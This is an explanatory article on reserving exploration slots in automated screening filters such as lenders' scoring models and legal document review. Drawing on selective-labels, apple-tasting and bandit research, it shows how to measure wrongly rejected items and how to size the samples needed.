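# Reserving exploration slots in automated screening to find the filter's mistakes

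## Why a filter cannot see its own mistakes

A filter here means any automated rule or model that scores items and decides which to admit, fund, review or investigate. Lenders filter loan applicants, employers filter résumés, journals filter submissions, and companies that run AI systems filter transcripts to pick the few that a person will read. The filter's owner normally learns how the chosen items turned out and learns nothing about the rest. To find out what the filter gets wrong, the owner can reserve exploration slots, which are units of capacity given to items the filter would have turned away, and see how those items turn out.

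Monedo, which made small consumer loans in Spain, ran a filter of this kind. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 59,593 Monedo loan applications from 2013 to 2019. The lender's scoring model accepted 39,579 of them and rejected 18,047. Of the accepted borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. The paper's table lists this rate as "Unknown" for the rejected applicants.

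Monedo could accept someone who would repay or someone who would default, and it could reject someone who would have defaulted or someone who would have repaid. Its accounts eventually showed which accepted applicants repaid and which defaulted. The two kinds of rejection looked identical, because rejected applicants had no loan to repay or default on. Monedo therefore had no ordinary way to notice a wrong rejection, in which it turned away someone who would have repaid.

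Monedo also lent to 1,967 people without scoring them first, and 66% of those loans went bad, compared with 39% of loans to applicants the filter accepted. The lender historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If both figures hold at those acceptance rates, roughly 73% to 84% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. This assumes that the two groups are comparable, and they may come from different years. The filter was useful, but probably about one in every four to six people it rejected would have repaid.

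The unscored loans also showed that the lender's accuracy checks were unreliable. A common measure of a scoring model is AUC, the chance that a randomly picked good case gets a better score than a randomly picked bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated AUC from accepted loans alone, the estimate was typically off by about 0.12, a large error when the useful range is only 0.5 to 1.

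### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general condition, in which outcomes are recorded only for the items that a decision-maker selected. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant skips the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

When a filter admits people or papers, the unobserved cases are the ones it rejects. When a filter raises alarms, they are the ones it doesn't flag, because only flagged cases are investigated. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes this problem in hotlines for reports of child maltreatment, where the agency observes an outcome only if a worker screens the case in. Similarly, a clinic has routine measurements for all its patients but a firm diagnosis only for those it sent for the test. Staff therefore see false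 alarms every day, but missed cases go unnoticed, at least until they turn into something worse.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted applicants who resemble them. The selection must have depended only on recorded information, and every kind of case must have had some real chance of selection. The first condition fails if, for example, a judge reacts to something in the courtroom that never enters the file, and the data can then only narrow the filter's performance to a range. The second fails when the filter has a strict cut-off score, as most automated filters do, because no one below the cut-off was ever accepted and there is no one to compare the rejected applicants with.

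### Elusion and miss rate

Suppose a filter handles 1,000 applicants and lets 100 through.

| | Deserved to pass | Did not deserve to pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Turned away | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The owner knows the 80, the 20 and the row totals, but does not observe the 45 or the 855. If those were 450 and 450 instead, every number the owner can check would be the same, including the reassuring 80% of admissions that were right.

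Two rates measure a filter's wrong rejections. Elusion is the share of turned-away items that are wrong rejections, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The term comes from legal document review, in which lawyers use software to find relevant papers in huge collections. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for that company's review software, defines it as the "error rate of the discard pile". The miss rate is the share of all deserving items that the filter turned away, here 45 out of 125, or 36%. (Document reviewers usually report the complement, recall, which is 64%.) Elusion can be much lower than the miss rate because the filter usually turns away far more items than there are deserving ones, so interpreting a claim of "only 5%" errors among rejections requires knowing how many rejections there were.

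The measured miss rate also depends on which rejected documents are counted. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for e-discovery specialists, describes a hypothetical review of five million documents. Human reviewers read one million, marking 250,000 as relevant and discarding 750,000, and the software leaves the other four million unread. In a sample of the unread documents, 2% are relevant (the elusion rate), which implies 80,000 missed documents and a miss rate of 24%. But in a sample of the documents the reviewers discarded, 40% are relevant. Including those, and correcting for some documents wrongly marked relevant, raises the miss rate to 63%.

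In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied a keyword search system that held just under 40,000 documents for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and they kept sending searches back for revision until they declared in writing that they had them. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material they thought likely to hold relevant documents, and mixed these in so that the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate, because the samples did not cover the whole database.

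The lawyers had seen only what they retrieved, and on average 79% of it was relevant, so their error of judgment was not carelessness. The software is forty years old, and its miss rate should not be assumed to hold for a modern model, but the lawyers' error had nothing to do with the software's age.

### How retraining locks a mistake in

A learning filter's mistakes may get worse as data comes in, because that data depends on what the filter let through. Owners often assume that the filter will correct itself over time.

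Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example. Every applicant would repay, and each has a feature *x* that is −1 for nine in ten applicants and +1 for the rest. The model's score is *θx*, where *θ* is between 0 and some limit *B*, and it accepts anyone who scores 0 or more. Trained on everybody, the model settles at *θ* = 0 and accepts everybody. If *θ* instead starts slightly above 0, the model rejects the nine in ten with *x* = −1, and they drop out of the training data. The remaining tenth all repay, so a higher *θ* always fits the visible data better, and a single round of retraining raises it to *B*. *θ* is then as far from the correct value as its range allows, and the model rejects 90% of good applicants, yet everyone it accepts repays. This happens even though the population never changes or reacts to anything.

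That proof shows the worst can happen, but in a model deliberately too simple to recover. Kozodoi and colleagues found a less extreme result when they simulated a lender that retrains on its accepted applicants through 500 batches of applications. The lender's model improved as loans accumulated, but the share of bad loans among those it would accept averaged about six percentage points higher than for a model trained on every applicant's outcome. The lender's own evaluation was off by much more. Judged on past acceptances, the model appeared to let in 1.4% bad loans, but on a representative sample the figure was 21%.

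### Four ways into permanent exclusion

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, study the case in which a filter rejects everyone in a group in every period, no matter how often its owner retrains it. They call this censoring and describe four ways it can start. Censoring can be harmless if everyone in the group would have defaulted, but the owner cannot tell whether they would have, because no one in the group is ever accepted.

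The most obvious reason a filter's mistakes go undetected is unrepresentative training data. American lenders long refused loans to people in "redlined" neighborhoods, so lending records contain few examples of these people repaying loans, and a model trained on those records continues to reject them.

Uneven data quality can also make a filter reject good applicants, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants deserve a loan, but noisy records make 40% of those 70 look undeserving. Only 42 of the 100 now look deserving, so a model that can't tell the applicants apart gives each a 42% chance. If it approves only applicants with a better than even chance, it rejects all 100.

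If a lender tightens its standards even once, such as in a recession, a group that falls below the new threshold will be missing from the data used to train later models. Finally, the population can shift. If home ownership becomes an optional question on the form, some owners will leave it blank, and the model will treat them as riskier than they are.

For each cause, Chien and colleagues built an artificial example and compared the observed AUC, calculated on the data the owner would have, with the true AUC, calculated on an unbiased sample.

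| Cause | Observed AUC, with the fault | Observed AUC, without it | True AUC, with the fault | True AUC, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| Uneven data quality | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Change of threshold | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| Shift in the population | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

In three of the four examples, the faulty system looks slightly *better* to its owner than the sound one. The data-quality example is a toy in which every accepted item gets the same prediction, so the observed AUC must be 0.5. Standard measures of a model's uncertainty also gave little warning.

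### Letting a few back in

Their main experiment tests what repairs the damage. It uses artificial applicants, so the experimenters know what every rejected person would have done. They first delete from the training set every deserving member of one group, which typically makes up 15% of the population. In each of 12 periods, a logistic regression (a standard model that turns features into a probability) scores 100 new applicants, along with earlier rejects who apply again, and approves anyone above 50%. The experimenters then add the outcomes of approved applicants to the training data and retrain the model. One version of the system also approves 1% of the denied applicants at random. For comparison, they run a system whose initial training set is intact.

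They ran this ten times for each of eight data-generating processes, which define how features and outcomes relate. In the "causal" processes the features drive repayment, in the "mixed" ones some features are only proxies, and in "gaming" applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The last process, "german", is larger and has seven features.

| Process | Observed AUC, no safeguard | True AUC, no safeguard | True AUC, 1% let in at random | True AUC, never excluded | Group approved, 1% at random | Group approved, never excluded |
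|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0.738 | 0.777 | 14.6% | 58.6% |
| causal_blind | 0.817 | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.782 | 12.3% | 33.5% |
| causal_linked | 0.837 | 0.766 | 0.809 | 0.836 | 16.6% | 56.7% |
| causal_equal | 0.792 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.774 | 12.1% | 33.7% |
| mixed_proxy | 0.799 | 0.679 | 0.739 | 0.776 | 14.9% | 59.8% |
| mixed_downstream | 0.813 | 0.697 | 0.764 | 0.802 | 16.0% | 63.1% |
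| gaming | 0.805 | 0.697 | 0.763 | 0.799 | 17.1% | 65.5% |
| german | 0.740 | 0.572 | 0.986 | 0.678 | 27.1% | 48.7% |

In the "causal" row, the owner sees an AUC of 0.795, but the true figure is 0.671, and the filter approves nobody from the excluded group in any of the 12 periods. Admitting 1% of rejects at random raises the true AUC to 0.738 and the group's approval rate from 0% to 14.6%. Had the exclusion never happened, these figures would have been 0.777 and 58.6%. In the first seven rows, random admission recovers between half and two thirds of the lost AUC. In the "german" row, random admission does far better than the system without the exclusion, which was supposed to be the best case. Something besides the exclusion must differ between those runs, so the row deserves little weight.

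The approval percentages probably understate the recovery, because they divide approvals by all applications, and rejected people who reapply increase that total. In the "causal" runs, the overall approval rate fell from 24.2% to 18.6% with random admission. Since this safeguard only adds approvals, the drop suggests that the number of applications grew.

Chien and colleagues also tried a rule they label "IPW", which gives more of the slots to applicants with the lowest scores. The label is confusing because inverse propensity weighting normally means correcting an estimate after the outcomes are known. They write that the rule approved more of the excluded group than uniform choice in all settings, but their results contradict this. It approved 21.3% against 14.6% for uniform choice in the "causal" runs, but only 1.2% against about 12% in "causal_blind" and "causal_equal".

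The other remedy tested was recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what to change so that they will pass next time. This worked well in the "causal" runs, where the features drive repayment: 41.6% of the excluded group's applications succeeded, or 53.0% when recourse was combined with random admission. But if applicants cannot make the required change, the group stays excluded, and if the features are only proxies, applicants learn to pass the screen without necessarily becoming more likely to repay. Random admission, given enough time, reaches every kind of rejected applicant.

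The simulated exclusion depends on a single variable that the model already uses, so a few contrary cases can correct it. A real exclusion might depend on a combination, such as being under 35 and having no credit card, and could take much longer to correct. Chien and colleagues calculate that if the excluded group makes up 1% of all rejects and the filter admits 1% of rejects, it would take about 100 periods to admit one member of the group, and one case is not enough to change a model. The number of exploration slots therefore needs to be calculated for each filter.

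The proposal is for a filter's owner to set aside part of its capacity, the reserve, for items the filter would turn away. The owner records how those items turn out, uses the results to estimate elusion and the miss rate, and feeds them back into training. If every turned-away item has the same known chance of a slot, no group is permanently excluded. Monedo's unscored loans came close to such a reserve, though some of those borrowers would have passed anyway. About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad, at a cost to both the lender and the borrowers. The cost to borrowers raises its own ethical questions.

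## Deciding whether a filter needs reserved slots

Each exploration slot gives up some immediate value for information that can improve later decisions. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing two machines sees only the payoff of the one she plays, so she can't earn from one while learning about the other. A filter's owner is in a worse position because she learns only from the items she accepts.

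### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave this problem its standard form. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The remedy is to make an ordinary learning algorithm, designed to get feedback on every item, accept some items it expects to be bad.

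Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) restate the rule and its proof in *Apple Tasting*. Suppose that, with full feedback, the algorithm would make at most *M*₊ wrong acceptances and *M*₋ wrong rejections before learning to classify items correctly. Over *T* items, the learner accepts every item the algorithm favors and accepts each of the others with probability √(*M*₋/*T*). The expected number of mistakes is then at most *M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋).

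The second term adds up two kinds of mistake. The learner accepts against the forecast with probability *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), which adds at most *Tp* = √(*TM*₋) acceptances, most of which may be bad apples. The learner also discards good apples, because a wrong rejection corrects the algorithm only if a random acceptance happens to catch it. About 1/*p* wrongly rejected good apples come up for each one caught, and the algorithm needs at most *M*₋ such corrections, so the learner discards up to about *M*₋/*p* = √(*TM*₋) good apples.

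For example, if *T* is 10,000 and *M*₋ is 4, the learner should accept 2% of the items it would otherwise reject. This leads to at most 200 extra acceptances and about 200 wrong rejections. Over a million items, the rate falls to 0.2%, but the maximum number of extra acceptances rises to 2,000. A filter that will screen more items should therefore explore a smaller share of them but a larger number. The rate doesn't need to be exact. In the first example, exploring at 1% or 4% instead of 2% raises the limit on extra acceptances and wrong rejections combined only from 400 to 500.

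No method avoids this loss in general. Raman and colleagues prove that, when some rule in the set under consideration is exactly right, the unavoidable number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*, depending on the set. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it meets that kind, and makes only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, among an unlimited number of kinds, mistakes grow with √*T*. So a filter that removes a few bad items from a mostly good stream may need no reserved slots, because it accepts nearly everything anyway, while picking a few good items out of a large pile is harder.

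Real outcomes are noisy, and usually no rule is exactly right. For this case, Raman and colleagues give an algorithm that weighs the advice of *N* candidate rules by their past performance and accepts each of *T* items with a probability of at least √(ln *N* / 2*T*). With ten rules and 10,000 items, this minimum is about 1.1%, and the algorithm is expected to make at most about 455 more mistakes than the best of the ten rules.

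An employer can choose the order in which it reviews applications. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that choose which item to consider next, such as a company deciding which applicants to interview. Choosing the order helps in some noiseless cases, where mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. When no rule is exactly right, regret still grows with roughly the square root of that number, so a good ordering doesn't remove the need to explore.

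These limits hold for the worst possible sequence of items. They also count every mistake equally, though a lender may lose far more on a default than it earns on a good loan. No owner knows *M*₋ in advance, either. For these reasons, the 2% in the example is not a recommended rate.

### When the best policy stops exploring

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, asks what an ideal decision-maker would do when the losses incurred while learning are counted. In his model, applicants arrive one at a time from a group whose members look identical and have the same unknown probability of success. Accepting an applicant gives a reward of 1 − *c* if they succeed and −*c* if they fail, and rejecting one gives 0. Accepting has a positive expected reward if the success probability is above *c*. Each applicant's reward has *γ* times the weight of the one before,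 where *γ* is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

The decision-maker knows only the number of outcomes seen, *n*, and the estimated success rate, *p̂*. The value of accepting the next applicant is the immediate expected gain, *p̂* − *c*, plus *γ* times the expected value of continuing with one more outcome known. Wei proves that the best policy, which needs no randomness, is to accept if this total is positive and reject otherwise.

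Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the estimate for a group is 75%, so accepting the next member loses 0.05 on average. If the estimate rests on the equivalent of two past outcomes, one success would raise it to 83%, and accepting each later member would then gain about 0.033 on average. With *γ* at 0.99, the weights of all future applicants add up to about 100. The chance of discovering a profitable group is therefore worth about 2.5, far more than the expected loss of 0.05. But if the same 75% rests on 1,000 outcomes, it would take 250 successes in a row to raise the estimate to 80%, so the decision-maker should reject.

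Rejection is then permanent, because the group produces no more outcomes that could change the estimate. If a good group's early members were unlucky, the ideal policy excludes the group forever. The policy is still ideal because, given the discounting, further checking would on average lose more than it gains.

The answer changes if the decision-maker cares only about the average reward over an unlimited future. Any finite loss from learning disappears in that average, and Wei proves that the best policies always keep some positive probability of acceptance. However, the result doesn't distinguish between accepting everyone and accepting one applicant in a thousand, so it cannot justify a reserve of any particular size.

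Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extends the discounted model to applicants who differ. If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the best policy treats each type as a separate problem and becomes stricter toward a type as its outcomes accumulate. A filter's owner can therefore stop exploring one type and continue with another. Both of Wei's main results for a single group assume that the group's success rate never changes. If the rate might change, old outcomes become less informative and permanent rejection is harder to defend.

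### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

Unlike Wei's policy, most filters accept whatever scores above a cut-off, without accounting for the value of learning. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen by simulating a bank that uses FICO credit scores ranging from 300 to 820. The bank profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid, but it doesn't know how repayment depends on the score. It first lends only to applicants above a starting cut-off, fits a logistic regression to the results, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%.

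In one simulation, researchers drew 10,000 scores for each starting cut-off between 500 and 800, and tested the resulting rules on a million simulated applicants. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more produced essentially useless rules, and more data didn't help. The model fitted the high scores it was trained on but extrapolated badly to lower ones. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

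Two proofs show why retraining may not correct a filter's mistakes. First, if a bank's original rule rejects a profitable group, a new rule that keeps rejecting it can perform as well as any other on the data the bank sees, so the bank has no evidence that it should change. Second, if each retrained version rejects everyone the last version rejected, a bank that starts out too strict never reaches the best rule. Some common learning algorithms behave this way once they make no errors on their training data, because they change only in response to errors. Other models extrapolate to applicants below the cut-off, so retraining may correct their mistakes through luck or good design.

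Kilbertus and colleagues show that the bank can learn the best rule if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. The bank can still accept all the applicants it expects to repay, and explore only among the others. A preset rule, such as accepting every *n*th applicant, works as well as a random one. Their analysis shows that a reserve can correct the filter, but it leaves out the cost of the loans made while learning, so it doesn't establish that the correction is worth the cost.

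### When ordinary decisions teach enough

Some decision-makers can learn without exploring. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study greedy algorithms, which always choose the option that currently looks best. Their motivation is partly ethical, because a doctor who explores gives some patients a treatment she believes is worse. If there are two treatments and the patients vary enough, each treatment will look best for some of them, so the doctor learns about both while giving every patient the one she thinks is best. Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, the slowest growth any algorithm can achieve in that setting. They also cite a later comparison on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms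 on more than 400.

The proof requires a condition called covariate diversity. For any weighted sum of the patients' features, the patients whose sum is zero or more must still vary in every direction by at least some fixed amount. This guarantees that each treatment goes to some minimum share of patients, however wrong the current estimates are. The proof also assumes that patients arrive independently from an unchanging population, and that the outcome depends on a weighted sum of their features. Without covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm may still succeed, but it can also settle permanently on the wrong choice.

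A filter with a hard cut-off can easily violate this condition. It accepts an item if a weighted sum of features exceeds a fixed number, and that number works like an extra feature with the same value for every item. If the estimates are pessimistic enough, every item falls on the rejected side, and the guaranteed minimum share is zero. The same can happen to one group. If a university admits students with a predicted grade above 3.0, and its model predicts a lower grade for everyone from a certain kind of school, it will admit none of them, however much they differ from one another. The university also learns nothing from a rejection, unlike the doctor, who sees an outcome whichever treatment she chooses.

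The greedy argument is stronger when rejected items are similar to accepted ones but slightly weaker than when they differ in kind. If they are similar, the accepted items may show how each feature affects the outcome, and the model can then extrapolate a short distance below the cut-off.

Bastani and colleagues also propose a compromise, Greedy-First, which begins without exploration and starts exploring only if tests show that its estimates aren't improving as fast as they should. A filter's owner can do something similar by counting how many recent acceptances belong to each kind of item. A kind with no acceptances is an obvious candidate for exploration. The count covers only features that the owner has recorded, so it can miss other kinds of items that the filter never accepts.

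### Cheaper sources of the same information

Before reserving slots, the filter's owner should check whether the outcomes of rejected items are available elsewhere. A rejected borrower may get a loan from another bank, and a rejected paper may appear in another journal. These records cost little and can cover many cases. They miss any item that everyone rejects, which is a serious gap if competing firms use similar filters. The outcome may also depend on who accepted the item. For example, someone who defaults on an expensive loan might have repaid a cheaper one.

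Appeals find individual wrong rejections, but they are a poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose 2% of rejected applicants appeal and half of them win. At least 1% of the rejections were wrong, but the appeals don't show how many of the other 98% were, so elusion could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Applicants who appeal are also likely to differ from those who don't, for example in confidence or understanding of the process. When a filter screens transcripts or documents instead of applicants, there are no appeals to count.

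If cases reach human reviewers by chance, differences in leniency provide a natural experiment. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this idea to compare algorithms with bail judges. Suppose a strict reviewer accepts 30 of every 100 cases, of which 27 turn out well, and a lenient one accepts 50, of which 41 turn out well. If the lenient reviewer would accept everything the strict one does, 14 of the 20 additional cases turn out well, so the strict reviewer is rejecting a group of cases with a 70% success rate. The comparison doesn't measure how the 50 cases that even the lenient reviewer rejects would turn out. It also can't be made when one automated filter with one cut-off handles every case, though records from before the filter was introduced may help.

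Expert agreement can stand in for a missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga et al.) proposes filling in missing labels where experts consistently reach the same decision. If experienced hotline workers would all screen out a certain kind of report, the model treats such reports as correctly screened out. This helps when outcomes are scarce and the experts have good reasons for agreeing. But it supplies no label where experts disagree, and it cannot reveal an error they all share, so an owner who suspects the filter has inherited its experts' prejudices needs actual outcomes.

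### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation can show whether a test is worthwhile. Suppose a one-off test of a filter loses 10 units of value, because exploration slots displace candidates who would have done better. The owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the filter has a serious fault that loses 60 units a year, and an 80% chance that the test would find such a fault. The expected gain from testing is 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 units a year, so the test is worthwhile only if the filter will stay in use for more than about 2.1 years (10 / 4.8).

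The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected gain per year | Years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Chance of a fault is 5% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Chance of a fault is 20% | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Fault costs 20 a year | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Fault costs 200 a year | 16 | 0.6 |
| Test finds 40% of faults | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Test costs 30 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The chance of a fault is the hardest input to estimate, because the owner doesn't see which rejections were wrong. Evidence that is easier to get than a test is useful even when it is incomplete. If outside records lower the owner's estimate from 10% to 5%, the filter must stay in use twice as long to justify the test. If a group with many applicants has no acceptances, the owner should probably raise the estimate.

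The calculation assumes that the owner gets the results immediately and can fix a fault at no cost. If loans take a year to show whether they will default, the filter has to last about 3.1 years for the test to break even, instead of 2.1. If repairing a fault costs 20 units, the expected cost of the test rises by 1.6 units and the break-even point moves from 2.1 to 2.4 years. A test can also wrongly indicate a fault and lead the owner to loosen a filter that was working well.

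A one-off test detects only the faults that exist at the time. If the population changes or the owner keeps retraining the model, new faults can appear, and the owner has to repeat the calculation. Suppose there is a new 10% chance of the same kind of fault each year. A yearly test is then worthwhile only while the filter has more than about 2.1 years left. This matches Wei's finding that an owner with a short horizon should eventually stop exploring, while one who expects to run the filter indefinitely has reason to continue.

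A reserve is more likely to be worthwhile if:

- the filter will stay in use for years after the results arrive;
- it has a hard cut-off and learns from the items it accepted;
- some kinds of item are almost never accepted;
- a wrong rejection is expensive, and accepting a bad item does limited harm.

It is less likely to be worthwhile if:

- the owner will soon replace the filter;
- the filter accepts nearly everything, or the rejected items closely resemble accepted ones;
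- comparable outcomes for rejected items are available elsewhere;
- a single bad acceptance could cause severe or irreversible harm;
- the owner would not change the filter whatever the results.

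## Choosing how many slots to reserve

The right size for a reserve depends on what its owner wants to learn. The owner may want to show that the filter's total error is below some limit, for example that no more than 1% of rejections are wrong, or to find at least one member of a group that the filter overlooks. An owner who already suspects such a group may want to estimate how many of its members deserve to pass, which takes about ten times as many slots as finding one.

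Reserving a fixed percentage of rejections, like the 1% in Chien and colleagues' simulation, suits none of these aims. The precision of a random sample depends on how many items it contains and hardly at all on the size of the pool. If a filter rejects 1,000 items, 1% is only 10 slots, and if 10% of the rejections are wrong, those slots will contain no wrong rejections about a third of the time. If it rejects a million, 1% is 10,000 slots, more than most owners need.

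### When the sample contains no wrong rejections

Suppose an owner draws a uniform sample of *n* rejected items, judges them correctly, and finds that none deserved to pass. If elusion is *e*, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest elusion that is still plausible is the one that gives this result a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

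For example, suppose a filter rejected 10,000 items, and the owner sampled 300 of them and found none that deserved to pass. The limit is 0.99%, so up to 99 of the rejected items may still have deserved to pass. If the filter admitted 400 deserving items, it may have missed up to 99 out of 499, or about 20%.

The formula treats each draw as independent, which makes the limit slightly too high when the sample is a large part of the pool. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If *M* of *R* rejected items are wrong rejections, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is C(*R* − *M*, *n*) / C(*R*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a sample of 300 items out of 10,000, the exact calculation lowers the limit only from 99 wrong rejections to 97.

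An owner who cares about the miss rate should choose a target for it and work backward to the number of slots. The table shows this calculation for the same filter, which admitted 400 deserving items and rejected 10,000 items.

| Miss rate to show, at most | Wrong rejections this allows | Slots needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 291 |
| 10% | 44 | 643 |
| 5% | 21 | 1,272 |

A good filter can easily fail such a test. If the filter had missed only 10 deserving items, a miss rate of 2.4%, a sample of 1,272 would still include at least one of them about 74% of the time. For a good filter to pass reliably, the owner should take a larger sample and allow a few wrong rejections.

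### When the sample contains some

If a sample of *n* contains *k* wrong rejections, the exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible elusion. The lower limit is the elusion at which *k* or more wrong rejections would turn up 2.5% of the time, which a spreadsheet can calculate as BETA.INV(0.025, *k*, *n* − *k* + 1). The upper limit is the elusion at which *k* or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time, or BETA.INV(0.975, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

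If 3 of the 300 sampled items are wrong rejections, the estimated elusion is 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.21% to 2.89%. That means 21 to 289 missed items and a miss rate between 5% and 42%, which is too wide a range for the owner to tell a good filter from a bad one. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many slots. With 1,200 slots and 12 wrong rejections, the interval for the miss rate would be 11% to 30%.

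### Finding a group and estimating its quality

If a group makes up a share *g* of rejections, the chance that *n* randomly filled slots include at least one member is 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 1% of rejections, 300 slots give a 95% chance. Even then, the group is found only if somebody notices that the sampled item is unusual.

Those 300 slots would contain three members of the group on average. Even if all three deserved to pass, the share of deserving members in the whole group could be as low as 29%. It takes 3,000 slots to see about 30 members, and nearly 4,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least 30. If 15 of 30 members deserve to pass, the interval is 31% to 69%, which is still wide but shows that the filter should not reject the whole group.

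If recorded features identify the group, the owner can stratify, which means dividing the pool into groups and sampling each separately. Seeing 30 members then takes 30 slots instead of 3,000. If the owner takes those 30 slots from a reserve of 300 and the other 270 contain no wrong rejections, the limit for the rest of the pool rises only from 0.99% to 1.10%. But ten groups with 30 slots each would use up the whole reserve, and stratifying doesn't help with a group that nobody has thought of.

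Pooling slots from several periods also helps. At 25 slots a month, an owner has 300 after a year, though 3,000 would take ten years. The total is meaningful only if the filter and the population stay roughly the same. If the owner retrained the filter nine months into the year, only 75 slots tested the current version, and finding no mistakes in them would give an upper limit of 3.9% on its elusion.

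### Elusion tests in legal discovery

In American lawsuits, each side searches its own files and gives the other side the relevant documents. Federal Rule 26(g) requires the lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, and many check their search with an elusion test, which samples the documents the search discarded. The law firm Sidley describes a 2023 decision in which a court-appointed special master called the test "a standard quality assurance practice" and put the usual sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents, based on 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that a judge also required the test for a simple keyword search in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018).

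The top of that range comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage. For a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence, the formula is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², which gives 2,401, or slightly less for a finite collection. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes the field's "odd fixation" on 2,399. Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search* notes that about 385 documents are enough for a 5% margin.

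The formula assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. Elusion is usually far lower, so a margin of two percentage points may be larger than the elusion. A sample of 2,400 with no relevant documents limits elusion to 0.12%, well below the nominal margin. But if the discard pile holds four million documents, 0.12% is still about 5,000 missed documents.

Lawyers disagree about whether low elusion shows high recall. Lee and Podolny, in *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, point out that the same elusion rate can be a good sign in one collection and a bad sign in another with few relevant documents. Suppose two searches each discard 100,000 documents with an elusion of 1%, so each misses 1,000 relevant documents. If one found 19,000 relevant documents and the other found 500, their recalls are 95% and 33%.

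An elusion test also misses relevant documents that human reviewers wrongly discarded, as in ACEDS's hypothetical review. The law firm Redgrave LLP compared two ways of reviewing about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioids. In one, described in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 reviewers worked with software that learned from their decisions. A sample of the discards contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection and found 73 relevant ones, of which the team had caught 64%. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 75%.

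ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison in which elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances, including one where the test gave 91% and a fuller sample gave 55%. The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but some judges have reached the same conclusion. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), Express Scripts proposed an elusion sample that left out documents its staff had checked. Judge Singh worried that this would make the recall figure unreliable and ordered the method from an earlier case, *Broiler Chicken*, which samples 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unread ones. Reviewing these 3,000 documents takes only a little more work than a large elusion test, and it checks for missed relevant documents among both those marked irrelevant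 and those left unread.

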